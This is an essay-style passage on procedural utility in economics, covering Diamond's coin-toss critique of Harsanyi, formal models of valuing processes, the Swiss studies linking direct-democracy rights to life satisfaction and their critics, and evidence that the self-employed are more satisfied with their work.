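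In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) replied with an example. Suppose a council has one flat to let, and Ada and Ben have equally good claims to it. Whoever gets the flat has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so the total is 1 whether the council chooses Ada or Ben. If the council tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of ½, and the total is still 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum therefore gives the council no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both of them a chance.

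The conflict is with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers one lottery to another, or is indifferent between them, the axiom requires this to stay the same when she mixes each of them with a third lottery in the same proportion. Let *A* mean that Ada gets the flat and *B* that Ben does. The council is indifferent between *A* and *B*. Now mix each of them half and half with *B*:

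- *A* becomes ½*A* + ½*B*, which is the coin toss.
- *B* becomes ½*B* + ½*B*, which is simply *B*.

The axiom requires the council to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the flat to Ben outright. But the council prefers the toss, so it violates the axiom. Choosing different utilities for *A* and *B* would not help, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two, which can't be higher than both.

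That argument assumes that all that matters is who ends up with the flat. If the council also cares how that person got it, there are four outcomes instead of two. Suppose giving the flat outright to either Ada or Ben is worth 10 to the council, and either of them winning it by a fair toss is worth 12. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12, which is more than 10. The council's preferences are consistent again, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts.

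The fuller description also explains why one toss is enough. If only final holdings count, a council that prefers tossing to giving will want to toss again after Ada wins, and again after every later toss. The economist Mark Machina discussed this problem in 1989, using the example of a mother who has one treat for two children. Under the fuller description, however, handing Ada the flat once she has won fairly completes the procedure, and another toss would take away something she had won.

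But the new outcomes fit awkwardly into expected utility theory, which assumes that people can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. No lottery can guarantee "Ada gets the flat by a fair toss", because a toss that she is certain to win is not fair. Once the coin has landed, it is certain that Ada has won, but the council can't choose that certainty beforehand. Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, makes the same argument about gambling. If "won by gambling" is part of the description of a million euros, the theory assigns a value to a sure million won by gambling, which nobody could offer.

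Diamond's example doesn't by itself show that anybody gets procedural utility. He thought that someone choosing for herself could reasonably care only about final results, but that society also has an interest in how it makes the choice. The council might be right to toss the coin even if Ada and Ben never found out how it decided. If they do know, and each gains 0.1 from having had a fair chance, the winner has 1.1, the loser has 0.1, and the total is 1.2. The toss is then better by Harsanyi's sum too, because the process has made both of them better off. Someone may prefer a fair lottery because she believes it is just or because she expects it to increase well-being, and only the increase in well-being is procedural utility.

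### Putting a price on a process

The simplest way to count that gain is with the additive formula that did not fit Hume's hunter:

*U = u(x) + v(p)*

Here *x* is the result and *p* is the process, so *u* is outcome utility and *v* is procedural utility. The model lets us calculate how much of a result someone would give up for a process she prefers.

Suppose a worker's utility from a yearly wage is the square root of the wage in pounds, and having a say in how the firm is run adds 10 units. A job without a say at £40,000 gives her 200 units. With a say, she needs only 190 units from her wage to be equally well off, which takes £36,100 (190²), so she would accept a pay cut of up to £3,900. A colleague with the same tastes who earns £90,000 gets 300 units from his wage and would accept a cut of up to £5,900, to £84,100 (290²). Both get the same utility from having a say, but the better-paid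 worker would give up more money for it because each pound adds less to his utility. The size of the pay cut workers would accept therefore doesn't directly show who benefits most from a process.

The model works only if a process adds the same utility whatever the result. Suppose a litigant's utility from winning is 10 if the hearing is fair and 9 if it is unfair, while her utility from losing is 5 if the hearing is fair and 1 if it is unfair. Fairness adds 1 unit when she wins and 4 when she loses, so no single value of *v* fits both cases. Hume's hunter also violates the assumption, because he gets nothing from chasing crows.

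Sen's garden party creates a different problem. When the host chooses the seats, the guest prefers the comfortable chair to the plain one, so *u* must be higher for the comfortable chair. When she chooses for herself, she takes the plain one, even though *v* changes by the same amount for both chairs and so should not alter her preference. One could save the model by counting "taking the best chair" and "leaving the best chair for others" as different processes. But then the process can't be described without mentioning the result, and the two can no longer vary separately.

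The obvious repair is to add a term that depends on both:

*U = u(x) + v(p) + w(x, p)*

If *w* can have a different value for every combination, this fits any ranking and is again a tautology. Restricting *w* in advance is more useful. For the litigant, we could set *w* to −3 when she loses an unfair hearing and 0 otherwise. Winning then adds 5 units, fairness adds 1, and losing unfairly subtracts another 3, which gives all four of her numbers. With only four combinations, this still just redescribes what we already knew, but the same −3 could be wrong for another kind of hearing.

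### Why Harsanyi left process out

Harsanyi knew that people care about process. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern had explicitly disregarded the utility or disutility of gambling itself, and he thought many readers had misinterpreted their theory by overlooking this. He already distinguished "process utility" from "outcome utility" sixteen years before Frey and colleagues introduced their version of the distinction.

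As Le Menestrel reports, Harsanyi argued in 1993 that expected utility theory must exclude process utility if utilities are to be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a sure £400 and an even chance of £1,000 or nothing. If £1,000 has a utility of 100 and nothing has a utility of 0, the gamble has a utility of 50, so £400 must too. But if she also dislikes gambling by 10 units, the gamble has a utility of only 40, and so does the £400. The utility of £400 inferred from the same choice therefore depends on how she feels about gambling itself.

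This would be a serious problem for Harsanyi's theory of social welfare. If his sum used the figure of 50, it would treat part of her dislike of gambling as a benefit she gets from £400. The 2025 review *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* concludes more generally that one can't infer from people's choices what is best for their welfare when the procedures themselves have drawbacks. Le Menestrel mentions the partial solution of comparing gambles only with other gambles, so that any feeling about risk is present on both sides. Researchers could similarly compare results that people reach by the same procedure.

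Harsanyi excluded process utility from this theory, but he stressed the need for a formal theory that would cover it. Game theorists had a similar difficulty. Frey and Stutzer report that the economist Matthew Rabin thinks one can't account for procedural utility by simply changing the payoffs of an ordinary game. Those payoffs depend only on what the players do. If a player also cares whether the other one meant to hurt her, the same moves can leave her better or worse off depending on what she thinks he intended.

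### Later models

Le Menestrel keeps expected utility for consequences and adds a separate ranking of processes. His main assumption is that someone who prefers both the process and the consequence of one option will choose it. So if she chooses an option with a worse consequence, she must prefer its process.

He applies this to a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. People choose between a sure million euros and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many choose the sure million from the first pair and the chance of five million from the second. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options.

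In Le Menestrel's model, the second choice shows how the person ranks consequences alone, because both options are gambles. She prefers the chance of five million, so by the rules of expected utility she must also rank the gamble's consequences above the sure million in the first choice. Since she takes the sure million anyway, she must dislike gambling.

Le Menestrel derives a further prediction, so the explanation can be tested on a choice it wasn't invented to fit. If three million replaces the one million everywhere, and she now prefers an 11% chance of three million to a 10% chance of five million, then both the consequences and her dislike of gambling favour the safer option. She should therefore take a sure three million over the corresponding gamble, and if she doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

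The model also explains the preferences of a mountaineer whom the economist Jacob Marschak had called irrational. The mountaineer prefers a climb with a 95% chance of survival to one with an 80% chance, but also to one that is perfectly safe. If he enjoys some danger and wants to live, he may well give up complete safety, but between two dangerous climbs he will take the one he is more likely to survive.

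But Le Menestrel's model only ranks processes. It can show that someone dislikes gambling but not how much, so it can't produce a price like the worker's £3,900. He has good reason to stop there, because measuring the value of a process separately would require combining each process with each result, and some combinations are impossible, such as gambling with a guaranteed result.

Diecidue and colleagues quantify the taste for gambling by giving sure results and gambles different utility functions. They prove that such a model must violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one should not turn down an option that is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Suppose a woman gets one unit of utility per pound, and certainty is worth an extra 5 units to her. A sure £100 is worth 105 units, while an even chance of £100 or £103 is worth 101.5. She takes the sure £100, although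 the gamble could not have left her with less money.

Economists usually regard such a choice as plainly irrational. It seems less so if she hates suspense, since she gives up an average of £1.50 to avoid a wait that is as bad for her as losing £5. Diecidue and colleagues allow that the model could be reasonable if the cost of gambling is a transaction cost, such as the trouble of signing a contract to settle who gets what. But if that trouble is a good reason to turn down the gamble, it is hard to see why an unpleasant wait could not be one too. The principle is sound for people who care only about money, and her choice breaks it because she also cares about avoiding suspense.

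Martin Sandbu returns to Sen's broader question in *Valuing Processes* (2007). He extends the economist's theory of preference so that people can rank processes as well as results, and asks whether their choices would still meet the usual tests of consistency. One of these is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses one option when she could have had another should not choose the other when both are available again. Sandbu proves that the axiom still holds under certain conditions of separability. Preferences are separable, broadly, when a person's ranking of one part of an option does not depend on the other parts. A worker who wants higher pay however the firm is run, and a say in running it whatever she earns, has separable preferences. The guest at the garden party does not, because the chair she prefers depends on who is choosing. To predict where she will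 sit, one would have to know how she ranks combinations of chair and chooser, not just how she ranks each separately.

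## Are people happier where they have more say in politics?

Swiss citizens vote on laws and public spending as well as in elections, and how easily they can force such a vote depends on where they live. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, reported that people are more satisfied with their lives where citizens can force these votes more easily. This may be because people value having a say, which would be procedural utility, or because citizens who can overrule politicians get better policies. Frey and Stutzer later tried to separate the two explanations by comparing citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but have no vote.

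### Rights in 26 cantons

Switzerland has 26 cantons, which are states with wide powers. Citizens of a canton can launch an initiative, a proposal to change the canton's constitution or laws. They can also demand a referendum on a new law or a large item of new spending. They usually must first collect a set number of signatures, often within a time limit, although some cantons hold certain referendums automatically. These rules differ greatly between cantons, while the rules for national votes are the same everywhere.

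Frey and Stutzer summarise a canton's participation rights in an index from 1 to 6, the average of separate scores for constitutional initiatives, legislative initiatives, referendums on laws and referendums on spending. A canton scores higher if it requires fewer signatures, gives people longer to collect them, and lets them challenge smaller amounts of spending. Stutzer and Frey (2000) list the rules behind the scores in *Stärkere Volksrechte* ("Stronger Popular Rights"). In Basel-Landschaft, which has the highest index (5.69), an initiative needed 1,500 signatures, less than 1% of the canton's voters, with no deadline. In Geneva, which has the lowest (1.75), it needed 10,000 signatures, about 5% of voters, within 120 days.

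The life satisfaction data come from the Swiss survey mentioned earlier, which other researchers carried out between 1992 and 1994 to study poverty. Most answers were near the top of the scale, and 29% of respondents gave the highest score, ten.

### Foreigners as a comparison group

Frey and Stutzer first split the cantons at an index of 4, which puts about half of the respondents on each side. The table shows average life satisfaction on the ten-point scale.

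| | Weaker rights | Stronger rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | 0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Citizens are 0.23 points more satisfied in cantons where rights are stronger, which could be because of the policies, the process or both. Foreigners use the same roads and hospitals, so if stronger rights led to better policies, foreigners should be more satisfied there too, but their average is almost the same in both groups of cantons. The gap between citizens and foreigners therefore grows from 0.55 points where rights are weaker to 0.80 where they are stronger. Frey and Stutzer interpret this 0.25-point increase as procedural utility.

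Economists call this calculation differences-in-differences. They mostly use it for changes over time, for example to compare the change among workers affected by a new law with the change among workers it doesn't affect. Everybody in the Swiss survey answered only once, so the cantons with weaker rights have to serve as the "before" group, although they differ from the others in much more than their referendum rules.

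The 0.25 estimate is also rather uncertain. Its standard error is 0.13, so if there were no difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

### Two thirds from the process?

Citizens and foreigners also differ in age, income, health and much else, so Frey and Stutzer then run a regression that takes these differences into account. Their model, an ordered probit, assumes that a person answers 9 instead of 8 once their underlying satisfaction passes a threshold. It estimates the thresholds instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. It also estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers underlying satisfaction when the others stay the same. An interaction term allows the effect of participation rights to differ between citizens and foreigners.

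For each extra point on the index, the share of citizens who are completely satisfied with their lives rises by 3.3 percentage points. Among foreigners, the rise is only about 1 point. Frey and Stutzer attribute the 1 point that both groups gain to better policies, and the additional 2.3 points that citizens gain to the process. On this reading, about two thirds of what citizens gain from stronger rights is procedural utility.

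Frey and Stutzer illustrate the size of this effect by comparing the cantons with the highest and lowest scores on the index. Basel-Landschaft scores 3.94 points above Geneva, so its citizens should be about 9.1 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied because of the process alone (3.94 × 2.3). Moving from the lowest income band to the highest adds only 6.5 percentage points, and Frey and Stutzer conclude that procedural utility makes more difference than the full range of incomes. This comparison slightly favours procedural utility, because people in the second-highest income band were more satisfied than those in the highest. Moving from the lowest band to the second-highest adds 9.3 percentage points, about the same as moving from Geneva to Basel-Landschaft.

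The two-thirds figure is very uncertain. In the underlying model, an extra index point raises citizens' satisfaction by 0.097 units, and the interaction term for foreigners is −0.067, which gives a ratio of about 0.7. But the 95% interval for the interaction term runs from roughly −0.14 to +0.01, so the true procedural share could be anywhere from none of the effect to all of it. The estimate becomes somewhat larger and more precise when the model also includes how many people vote or how many votes the canton holds.

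### Having a right and using it

Economists have long found it puzzling that people vote. One vote almost never changes the result, and voting takes time, so someone who cares only about results should stay at home. Several writers have suggested that people benefit from voting itself, for example by feeling that they have done their duty or by expressing a view. If so, cantons where more people vote might have more satisfied citizens.

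*Beyond Bentham* (Frey and Stutzer, 2001), an earlier version of the study, looked at turnout in 45 national votes between 1992 and 1994. Turnout ranged from about 40% in Vaud to 71% in Schaffhausen, the only canton where voting was compulsory. Citizens were 0.13 points more satisfied in cantons with high turnout, but foreigners, who had not voted, were also more satisfied there, by practically the same amount. A regression also showed no sign of procedural utility from voting.

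The final version adds the number of cantonal votes held over the same three years, which ranged from 4 in Jura and Neuchâtel to 37 in Zurich. The effect of the rights themselves remained, but among cantons with equally strong rights, residents were slightly less satisfied in those that held more votes. Frey and Stutzer suggest that frequent votes may be a sign of a divided society.

They had expected the right to participate to matter more than participation itself, because voting takes only a short time, while the right to vote is always there and people can choose whether to use it. Someone who never signs an initiative may still like knowing that she could.

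However, the evidence against a benefit from voting is weak. Turnout is an average for the whole canton, so it does not show whether voters were more satisfied than non-voters in the same canton. Comparing those two groups could also mislead. Frey and Stutzer point out that if people who enjoy voting vote and people who find it a chore don't, both groups are doing what suits them and may be equally satisfied.

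Stutzer and Frey also examined which rights matter most by giving some of them more weight in the index. The index was most strongly related to life satisfaction when they gave more weight to initiatives, and when they emphasized a low absolute number of required signatures and a long time to collect them. People may particularly value being able to raise an issue themselves, rather than only block what politicians propose. But initiatives also help people get better policies, and this analysis did not compare citizens with foreigners, so it cannot show how much of the relation comes from having the right itself and how much from the policies it leads to.

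### What the comparison assumes

To read the 0.25 points as citizens' procedural utility, one has to accept several assumptions:

- Foreigners benefit from the policies of direct democracy as much as citizens do.
- The political process makes no difference to foreigners' satisfaction apart from those policies.
- Nothing else widens the gap between citizens and foreigners in the cantons with stronger rights.
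- More satisfied foreigners are not especially likely to become citizens in those cantons.

The first assumption would fail if voters used their power against foreigners. Frey and Stutzer reply that national law sets most of the economic restrictions on foreigners, such as which professions they can enter, and that research on Switzerland has not found a serious problem of majorities oppressing minorities. But policies could favour citizens without any hostility. If citizens vote for the kind of schools and public transport they like, and foreigners would prefer something else, citizens will benefit more from the results. The method would count this benefit as procedural utility, although it is outcome utility.

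In *Beyond Bentham*, Frey and Stutzer acknowledge a different problem. Foreigners may feel worse about being unable to vote where voting matters more. Suppose that stronger rights lead to policies that make everybody 0.23 points more satisfied, and that exclusion costs foreigners 0.25 points. Citizens would then be 0.23 points more satisfied than citizens elsewhere, and foreigners 0.02 points less satisfied than foreigners elsewhere, as in the table. The process would affect well-being only by harming the people it leaves out, and citizens would get no procedural utility from their rights.

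They tried to test some alternative explanations. Foreigners are a smaller minority in cantons with stronger rights, which might make life harder for them. The share of foreigners ranged from 7.9% in Nidwalden to 37.5% in Geneva, but accounting for it hardly changed the result. The result also hardly changed when they accounted for how rich each canton was, in case richer cantons provide services that suit citizens better.

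Frey and Stutzer also looked separately at Swiss people with a second nationality and found that they did not benefit from stronger rights. If cantons with stronger rights simply treated foreigners worse, dual citizens should do as well there as other citizens, because they are legally Swiss. Frey and Stutzer therefore take the result as evidence against discrimination and in favour of procedural utility, assuming that dual citizens care less about Swiss politics or are less integrated.

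This result is also a problem for their own theory, in which having the right to vote is what counts, because dual citizens have the same right as other Swiss citizens. Perhaps they don't benefit because they value the right less, but nobody measured this. The result would also make sense if people from long-established Swiss families were more satisfied in those cantons for reasons unrelated to voting.

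Frey and Stutzer argue more convincingly that citizenship is mostly a matter of law. Foreigners had to live in Switzerland for years, master the local language and know the constitution before they could apply. Citizens could not give up their citizenship without leaving the country. Still, some foreigners who qualify choose not to apply. If the most contented of them apply more often in cantons where citizenship brings more rights, those who remain foreigners there will be less satisfied on average, and the gap in satisfaction between citizens and foreigners will be wider even without any procedural utility.

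Foreigners were not excluded from voting in every canton, either. Jura has let them vote on cantonal matters since 1978, according to *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011), but the canton is too small for this to have changed the result much.

### French speakers and German speakers

A more serious problem is that the cantons with weak rights mostly speak a different language from those with strong rights. Of the five with the lowest index, four are mainly French-speaking (Geneva, Neuchâtel, Vaud and Fribourg) and the fifth, Ticino, is Italian-speaking. French speakers in the survey were also less satisfied with their lives, averaging 7.84 compared with 8.33 for German speakers.

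Stutzer and Frey consider three explanations for this. The French and German words for "satisfied" may have slightly different meanings. French speakers may have a culture with a less cheerful outlook. Or they may be less satisfied because they have less say in politics. Stutzer and Frey counter the first explanation by citing the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who observed that Swiss speakers of German, French and Italian are all more satisfied than the people of Germany, France and Italy. This shows that language can't explain why Switzerland as a whole scores so highly, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of language on the differences within Switzerland.

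When Stutzer and Frey controlled for each respondent's language, an extra point on the index of participation rights raised the share of completely satisfied people by 1.3 percentage points, about half the earlier estimate of 2.7. They still found the effect statistically significant, but they seem to have overstated its precision. People in the same canton share the same rights and many other circumstances, so 6,000 respondents in 26 cantons do not provide 6,000 independent pieces of evidence about cantonal rights. Frey and Stutzer's later paper corrects for this, and its estimate for rights is about 3.2 times its standard error. The uncorrected estimate in the 2000 paper, before the language controls, was of a similar size but 11 times its standard error. With the language controls it was only 3.3 times its standard error, so a similar correction would probably leave it well short of statistical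 significance.

Controlling for language could also lead a model to underestimate the effect of political rights, if French speakers are less satisfied because they have fewer rights. To check, Stutzer and Frey compared French and German speakers within three bilingual cantons (Bern, Fribourg and Valais), where both groups have the same cantonal rights. If culture made French speakers less satisfied, the difference should appear there too. They found no significant difference and concluded that the language controls were probably hiding part of the effect of rights. But the samples were small, with only about 60 French speakers in Bern and 45 German speakers in Fribourg, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference as large as the national one.

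Among German speakers alone, stronger rights went with higher satisfaction in all twelve versions of the index tested, and the relation was statistically significant at the 5% level in six. Among French speakers it was never significant, which is not surprising because French-speaking cantons have fairly similar rights.

*Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) reached a different conclusion with newer data from the Swiss Household Panel. It found no robust relation between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language. It also found none within the language groups, which conflicts with the earlier result for German speakers.

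Frey and Stutzer had already controlled for language in the study with the foreigners, but they used the main language of the canton, whereas Sousa-Poza and colleagues used the language people speak at home. A German speaker in a mainly French-speaking canton counts as living in a French-speaking area in the first study and as a German speaker in the second. The choice seems to affect the result, since the estimate in *Stärkere Volksrechte* also fell sharply with a control for each person's own language.

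The two papers also address different questions. Sousa-Poza and colleagues looked at whether people are more satisfied in cantons with more direct democracy, whereas the claim about procedural utility is that citizens benefit more than foreigners. They found no general relation, which doesn't directly refute that claim but does make it less plausible. Citizens were more than 80% of the population in the early 1990s, so a large benefit to them should be visible in the overall figures, unless stronger rights also made policies worse.

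Language could still bias the comparison with foreigners even after controlling for it in the usual way. The controls in Frey and Stutzer's model shift predicted satisfaction by the same amount for everyone in a canton, so they would not remove a difference between language regions in how well foreigners settle in. For example, immigrants from Italy or Portugal may learn French more easily than German and so feel more at home in Geneva than in Basel. The gap between citizens and foreigners would then be wider in German-speaking cantons, which also have stronger political rights. To account for this, the model would have to let language affect foreigners and citizens differently.

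### Satisfaction with life and with democracy

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter reasoned that direct democracy should make people more satisfied with how democracy works, which should then make them more satisfied with their lives. They tested both steps with a 2006 telephone survey that asked 5,565 residents to rate each kind of satisfaction from 0 to 10. The average was 8.1 for life and 6.3 for Swiss democracy.

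The second step was weak. People who were more satisfied with democracy were only slightly more satisfied with their lives, with a correlation of 0.09. If political rights affect life satisfaction only by this route, the effect must be very small. Even if the whole relation were causal, someone who became two points more satisfied with democracy would gain less than 0.2 points of life satisfaction.

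Frey and Stutzer's theory does not clearly require this route, though. They think political rights make people feel that they govern their own lives, which differs from approving of how the system works. A citizen with strong rights might feel respected and influential but still be annoyed that the majority often votes against her. A low correlation counts against the theory only if feeling influential would raise people's ratings of Swiss democracy.

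Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also tested the relation between rights and life satisfaction directly. At first they found, much as Frey and Stutzer had, that each extra point on the index went with about 0.09 points more life satisfaction. When they controlled for language, and in most cases also for religion or the canton's finances, the estimate fell to between 0.01 and 0.03. None of their twelve models, six for rights and six for the number of votes, showed a substantial benefit.

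These results don't prove that the benefit is zero. The correlation between a canton's participation rights and its share of German speakers is 0.82, so few cantons are high in one and low in the other. This makes the estimates imprecise, and in several models the range of plausible values still reaches about 0.09, the size of the original effect. Interviewing more people would not help much, because there would still be only 26 cantons.

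Their results on using the rights are almost the reverse of Frey and Stutzer's. People were somewhat more satisfied with democracy in cantons that held more votes, but the rights themselves made no clear difference once the models included language. Going from one cantonal vote a year to twelve raised satisfaction by 0.4 to 0.5 points. This evidence is not very strong, since the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two of the six models. But the number of votes has little to do with language, so this result is less open to the objection about French-speaking cantons.

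Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter argue that if the process is what counts, using a right should matter more than having it. A campaign before a referendum informs people, gives them a chance to argue with one another, and may make them more willing to accept the result. Frey and Stutzer could reply that an unused right is part of the process too, because politicians will take more notice of what voters want if they know voters can overrule them. People may rate the political system more highly after taking part in it, and also feel more secure all the time because they know they can take part. The two findings concern different kinds of satisfaction, so they don't contradict each other.

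Foreigners in the survey were about 0.4 points less satisfied with life than citizens, but about 0.5 points more satisfied with Swiss democracy. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter think this casts doubt on Frey and Stutzer's explanation, because people who resent having no vote should rate democracy lower. The result doesn't suggest that exclusion makes foreigners bitter about the system. But they may be comparing it with politics in the countries they came from, and people can admire a system while still wishing they could take part in it.

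In 2000, Neuchâtel followed Jura in letting foreigners vote on cantonal matters, which offers another way to test the theory. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found that people in these two cantons were less satisfied with democracy than people elsewhere, and that foreigners there were about as satisfied as citizens. But both cantons are French-speaking, and a comparison at a single date can't show whether getting the vote changed anything. A study that followed foreigners in Neuchâtel from before the change to after it would be more informative.

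### Later work

In *Institutions and Life Satisfaction*, a review of research on political, legal and economic institutions, Berggren and Bjornskov (2020) conclude that life satisfaction is related to both democracy and direct democracy. But democracies may have more satisfied citizens because they are better governed, so this doesn't show how much of the relation is due to the way decisions are made.

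Stutzer still counts procedural utility as a source of well-being in a later paper on happiness and public policy. He uses it to argue against governments choosing policies by their measured effect on happiness, since people may also care how the government reaches its decisions. He wants research on well-being to inform democratic debate rather than replace it. This argument concerns how to use such research and does not address the objection about language.

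### Letting chance decide who votes

An experiment can avoid that objection by assigning people to different political procedures at random. The economist Benjamin Olken did this in 49 Indonesian villages that were due to choose local development projects (*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, 2010). He assigned some villages to decide by plebiscite, in which villagers voted directly, and others to decide at meetings of representatives. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of villages should not differ systematically in language, religion or wealth.

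Villagers were much more satisfied where they had voted, although the procedure had far less effect on which projects the villages chose. This is closer to the ideal test of procedural utility than the Swiss comparison, since the villages reached similar decisions in different ways. But the villagers with a plebiscite also knew more about the projects and expected to benefit more from them. Some of their satisfaction may therefore have come from the results they expected, even if the projects were similar.

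Olken asked villagers about the projects and how they had been chosen, not about their lives as a whole. His experiment suggests that taking part in decisions makes people more satisfied with politics, as does the Swiss finding that people think better of democracy where they vote more often. The evidence that taking part makes people more satisfied with their lives is much weaker, because it depends on comparing Swiss cantons that differ in language as well as in political rights.

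## Do people benefit from deciding for themselves?

A Swiss voter shares each decision with thousands of other people and votes only a few times a year. A self-employed plumber decides every day which jobs to take and how to do them, while an employed plumber has to follow a manager's instructions. If people get procedural utility from deciding for themselves, it should be easier to detect at work than in politics.

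### Working without a boss

In *Being Independent Is a Great Thing*, Frey and Benz (2003) compared the job satisfaction of self-employed people and employees. They had data on 11,700 people in West Germany (1984–2000), 13,380 in Britain (1991–1999) and 3,431 in Switzerland (1999). Most of the Germans and Britons answered in several years.

| | Scale | Self-employed | Employees | Gap | Gap after controls |
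|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0–10 | 7.45 | 7.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Britain | 1–7 | 5.61 | 5.40 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | 0–10 | 8.47 | 8.06 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The controls include income, weekly hours, age, sex, education, time in the job, occupation and industry. For West Germany, Frey and Benz distinguished 88 occupations and 45 industries, so they were roughly comparing a self-employed plumber with an employed plumber who earns as much and works as long. The remaining gaps are clearly distinguishable from zero but not large, at about a tenth of a standard deviation in West Germany and Britain and a sixth in Switzerland. Two random employees will usually differ by much more.

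Frey and Benz point out that controlling for income can by itself create a gap in satisfaction between the self-employed and employees. Suppose everyone values independence at £3,000 a year, and the self-employed earn £3,000 less than similar employees for that reason. The two groups are then equally satisfied, but a self-employed person will be more satisfied than an employee on the same income. Frey and Benz therefore repeated the analysis without controlling for income or hours, and the results were much the same. The self-employed seem to be more satisfied overall, not just more satisfied than employees on the same income.

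### Following people into self-employment

Frey and Benz followed the same people as they moved into or out of self-employment and found that they were more satisfied in the years when they were self-employed, by 0.11 points in West Germany and 0.16 in Britain. The German figure narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Following the same people removes the effect of any lasting difference in temperament, such as cheerful people being more likely to start businesses.

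These averages combine people with very different experiences. Those who became self-employed and stayed so gained about 0.35 points in both countries. Those who gave up self-employment had been no more satisfied during it than afterwards, and if anything slightly less. People seem to benefit from independence if it suits them, so a random employee forced to start a business might gain nothing.

A new job of any kind can be a welcome change, so Frey and Benz also looked at employees who moved once to another firm and stayed there. These employees gained 0.14 points in West Germany and 0.07 in Britain, while people who went into business for themselves gained about 0.4 in the same analysis. Optimism about the business could still explain the difference. Someone who has just opened a café may be pleased with her job because she expects it to make her rich in five years, and the data include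 her present income but not her expectations. Following the same person over time removes the effect of a permanently optimistic outlook, but not the effect of temporary optimism about a new business.

The fall of the Berlin Wall provided another test. The East German state had severely restricted self-employment, and the share of workers who were self-employed rose from only about 2% in its last year to about 7% by 1993. In 1990, people who had become self-employed straight after the change were about 1.5 points more satisfied with their work than employees, a far larger gap than in the West. The analysis accounts for how satisfied people remembered being with life five years earlier, so the newly self-employed don't seem to have been happier to begin with.

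Frey and Benz describe this as a sort of natural experiment, but the new freedom applied to everybody, and people still chose whether to use it. The 1990 estimate also depends on only around 23 people, because about 3.4% of some 2,700 workers were self-employed and only a quarter of those had started since the change. The self-employed were more satisfied than employees in every year from 1991 to 2000, but the gap was smaller than it had been for these newcomers, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level only in 1992 and 1996.

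### What do the self-employed enjoy?

If people dislike hierarchy, employees should also be less satisfied in larger organisations. Frey and Benz found this in all three countries, although satisfaction stopped falling once firms had a few hundred workers. Most self-employed people work alone or in small firms, which could explain some of their higher satisfaction. When Frey and Benz accounted for firm size, the gap between the self-employed and employees shrank by about a sixth in West Germany, by half in Britain and by more than half in Switzerland, where it was no longer statistically significant.

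They interpret this as evidence that people dislike large hierarchies. But the number of workers is only a rough measure of hierarchy, since the owner of a small firm can be more overbearing than a manager in a big one. Small firms may also offer friendlier colleagues or more varied work.

Some self-employed people supervise others and might enjoy that authority. In Britain and Switzerland, people who supervised others were more satisfied with their jobs, but accounting for this hardly changed the gap in job satisfaction between self-employed people and employees.

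In Britain, people also rated aspects of their jobs. When Frey and Benz adjusted for satisfaction with job security and hours, the advantage of self-employment grew. When they adjusted instead for satisfaction with the work itself and with using one's own initiative, the advantage disappeared, and so did the effect of firm size. Frey and Benz regard this as strong evidence that the difference is procedural. However, satisfaction with "the actual work itself" is close to job satisfaction, so adjusting for it would probably remove most differences in job satisfaction, whatever their cause. Satisfaction with the work also includes enjoyment of the tasks, which is closer to Hume's enjoyment of occupation than to the enjoyment of having no boss.

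Frey and colleagues concede that studies like this can't hold outcomes perfectly constant, because researchers don't observe many features of people's jobs. Being one's own boss could also count as an outcome, but they prefer to call it procedural because it comes from a different way of making decisions. In the published version of the study, Benz and Frey (2008) call the two ways of making decisions "market" and "hierarchy". These terms are perhaps more accurate than "independence", because the self-employed still have to please their customers, and a freelancer's one big client can be much like a boss.

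### Earning less to be independent

People also seem to give up money for independence. Frey and Benz cite the economist Barton Hamilton, who found in 2000 that the self-employed tend to earn less and work more than similar employees. If they know they could earn more in a job, the difference is the income they give up to be their own boss. But some may have expected their business to do better than it did, and the self-employed also tend to underreport their incomes. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, warn against attributing unexplained differences in pay to a taste for autonomy, because the differences could come from anything the researchers measured badly or left out.

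Newer research still links self-employment with job satisfaction, as Binder and Blankenberg discuss in *Self-employment and Subjective Well-Being* (2021). The findings on life satisfaction are less consistent. In *The role of work values in the subjective quality-of-life* (2022), Vörös cites studies in which entrepreneurs were more satisfied with their lives than employees, but also a 2019 study by Bencsik and Chuluun in which self-employed Americans were less satisfied and more stressed. Self-employed people might enjoy their work more and still be no better off if it takes over their evenings and weekends. Job satisfaction alone would then exaggerate what they gain from independence.

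### Putting a price on a decision right

Surveys can't show how the same person would feel in the same job with and without a boss. Experimenters can come closer by offering people the same chances of winning the same money, with and without the right to decide. But most of these experiments measure how much people will give up for that right (decision utility), rather than how satisfied it makes them (experienced utility), which is what the job surveys concern.

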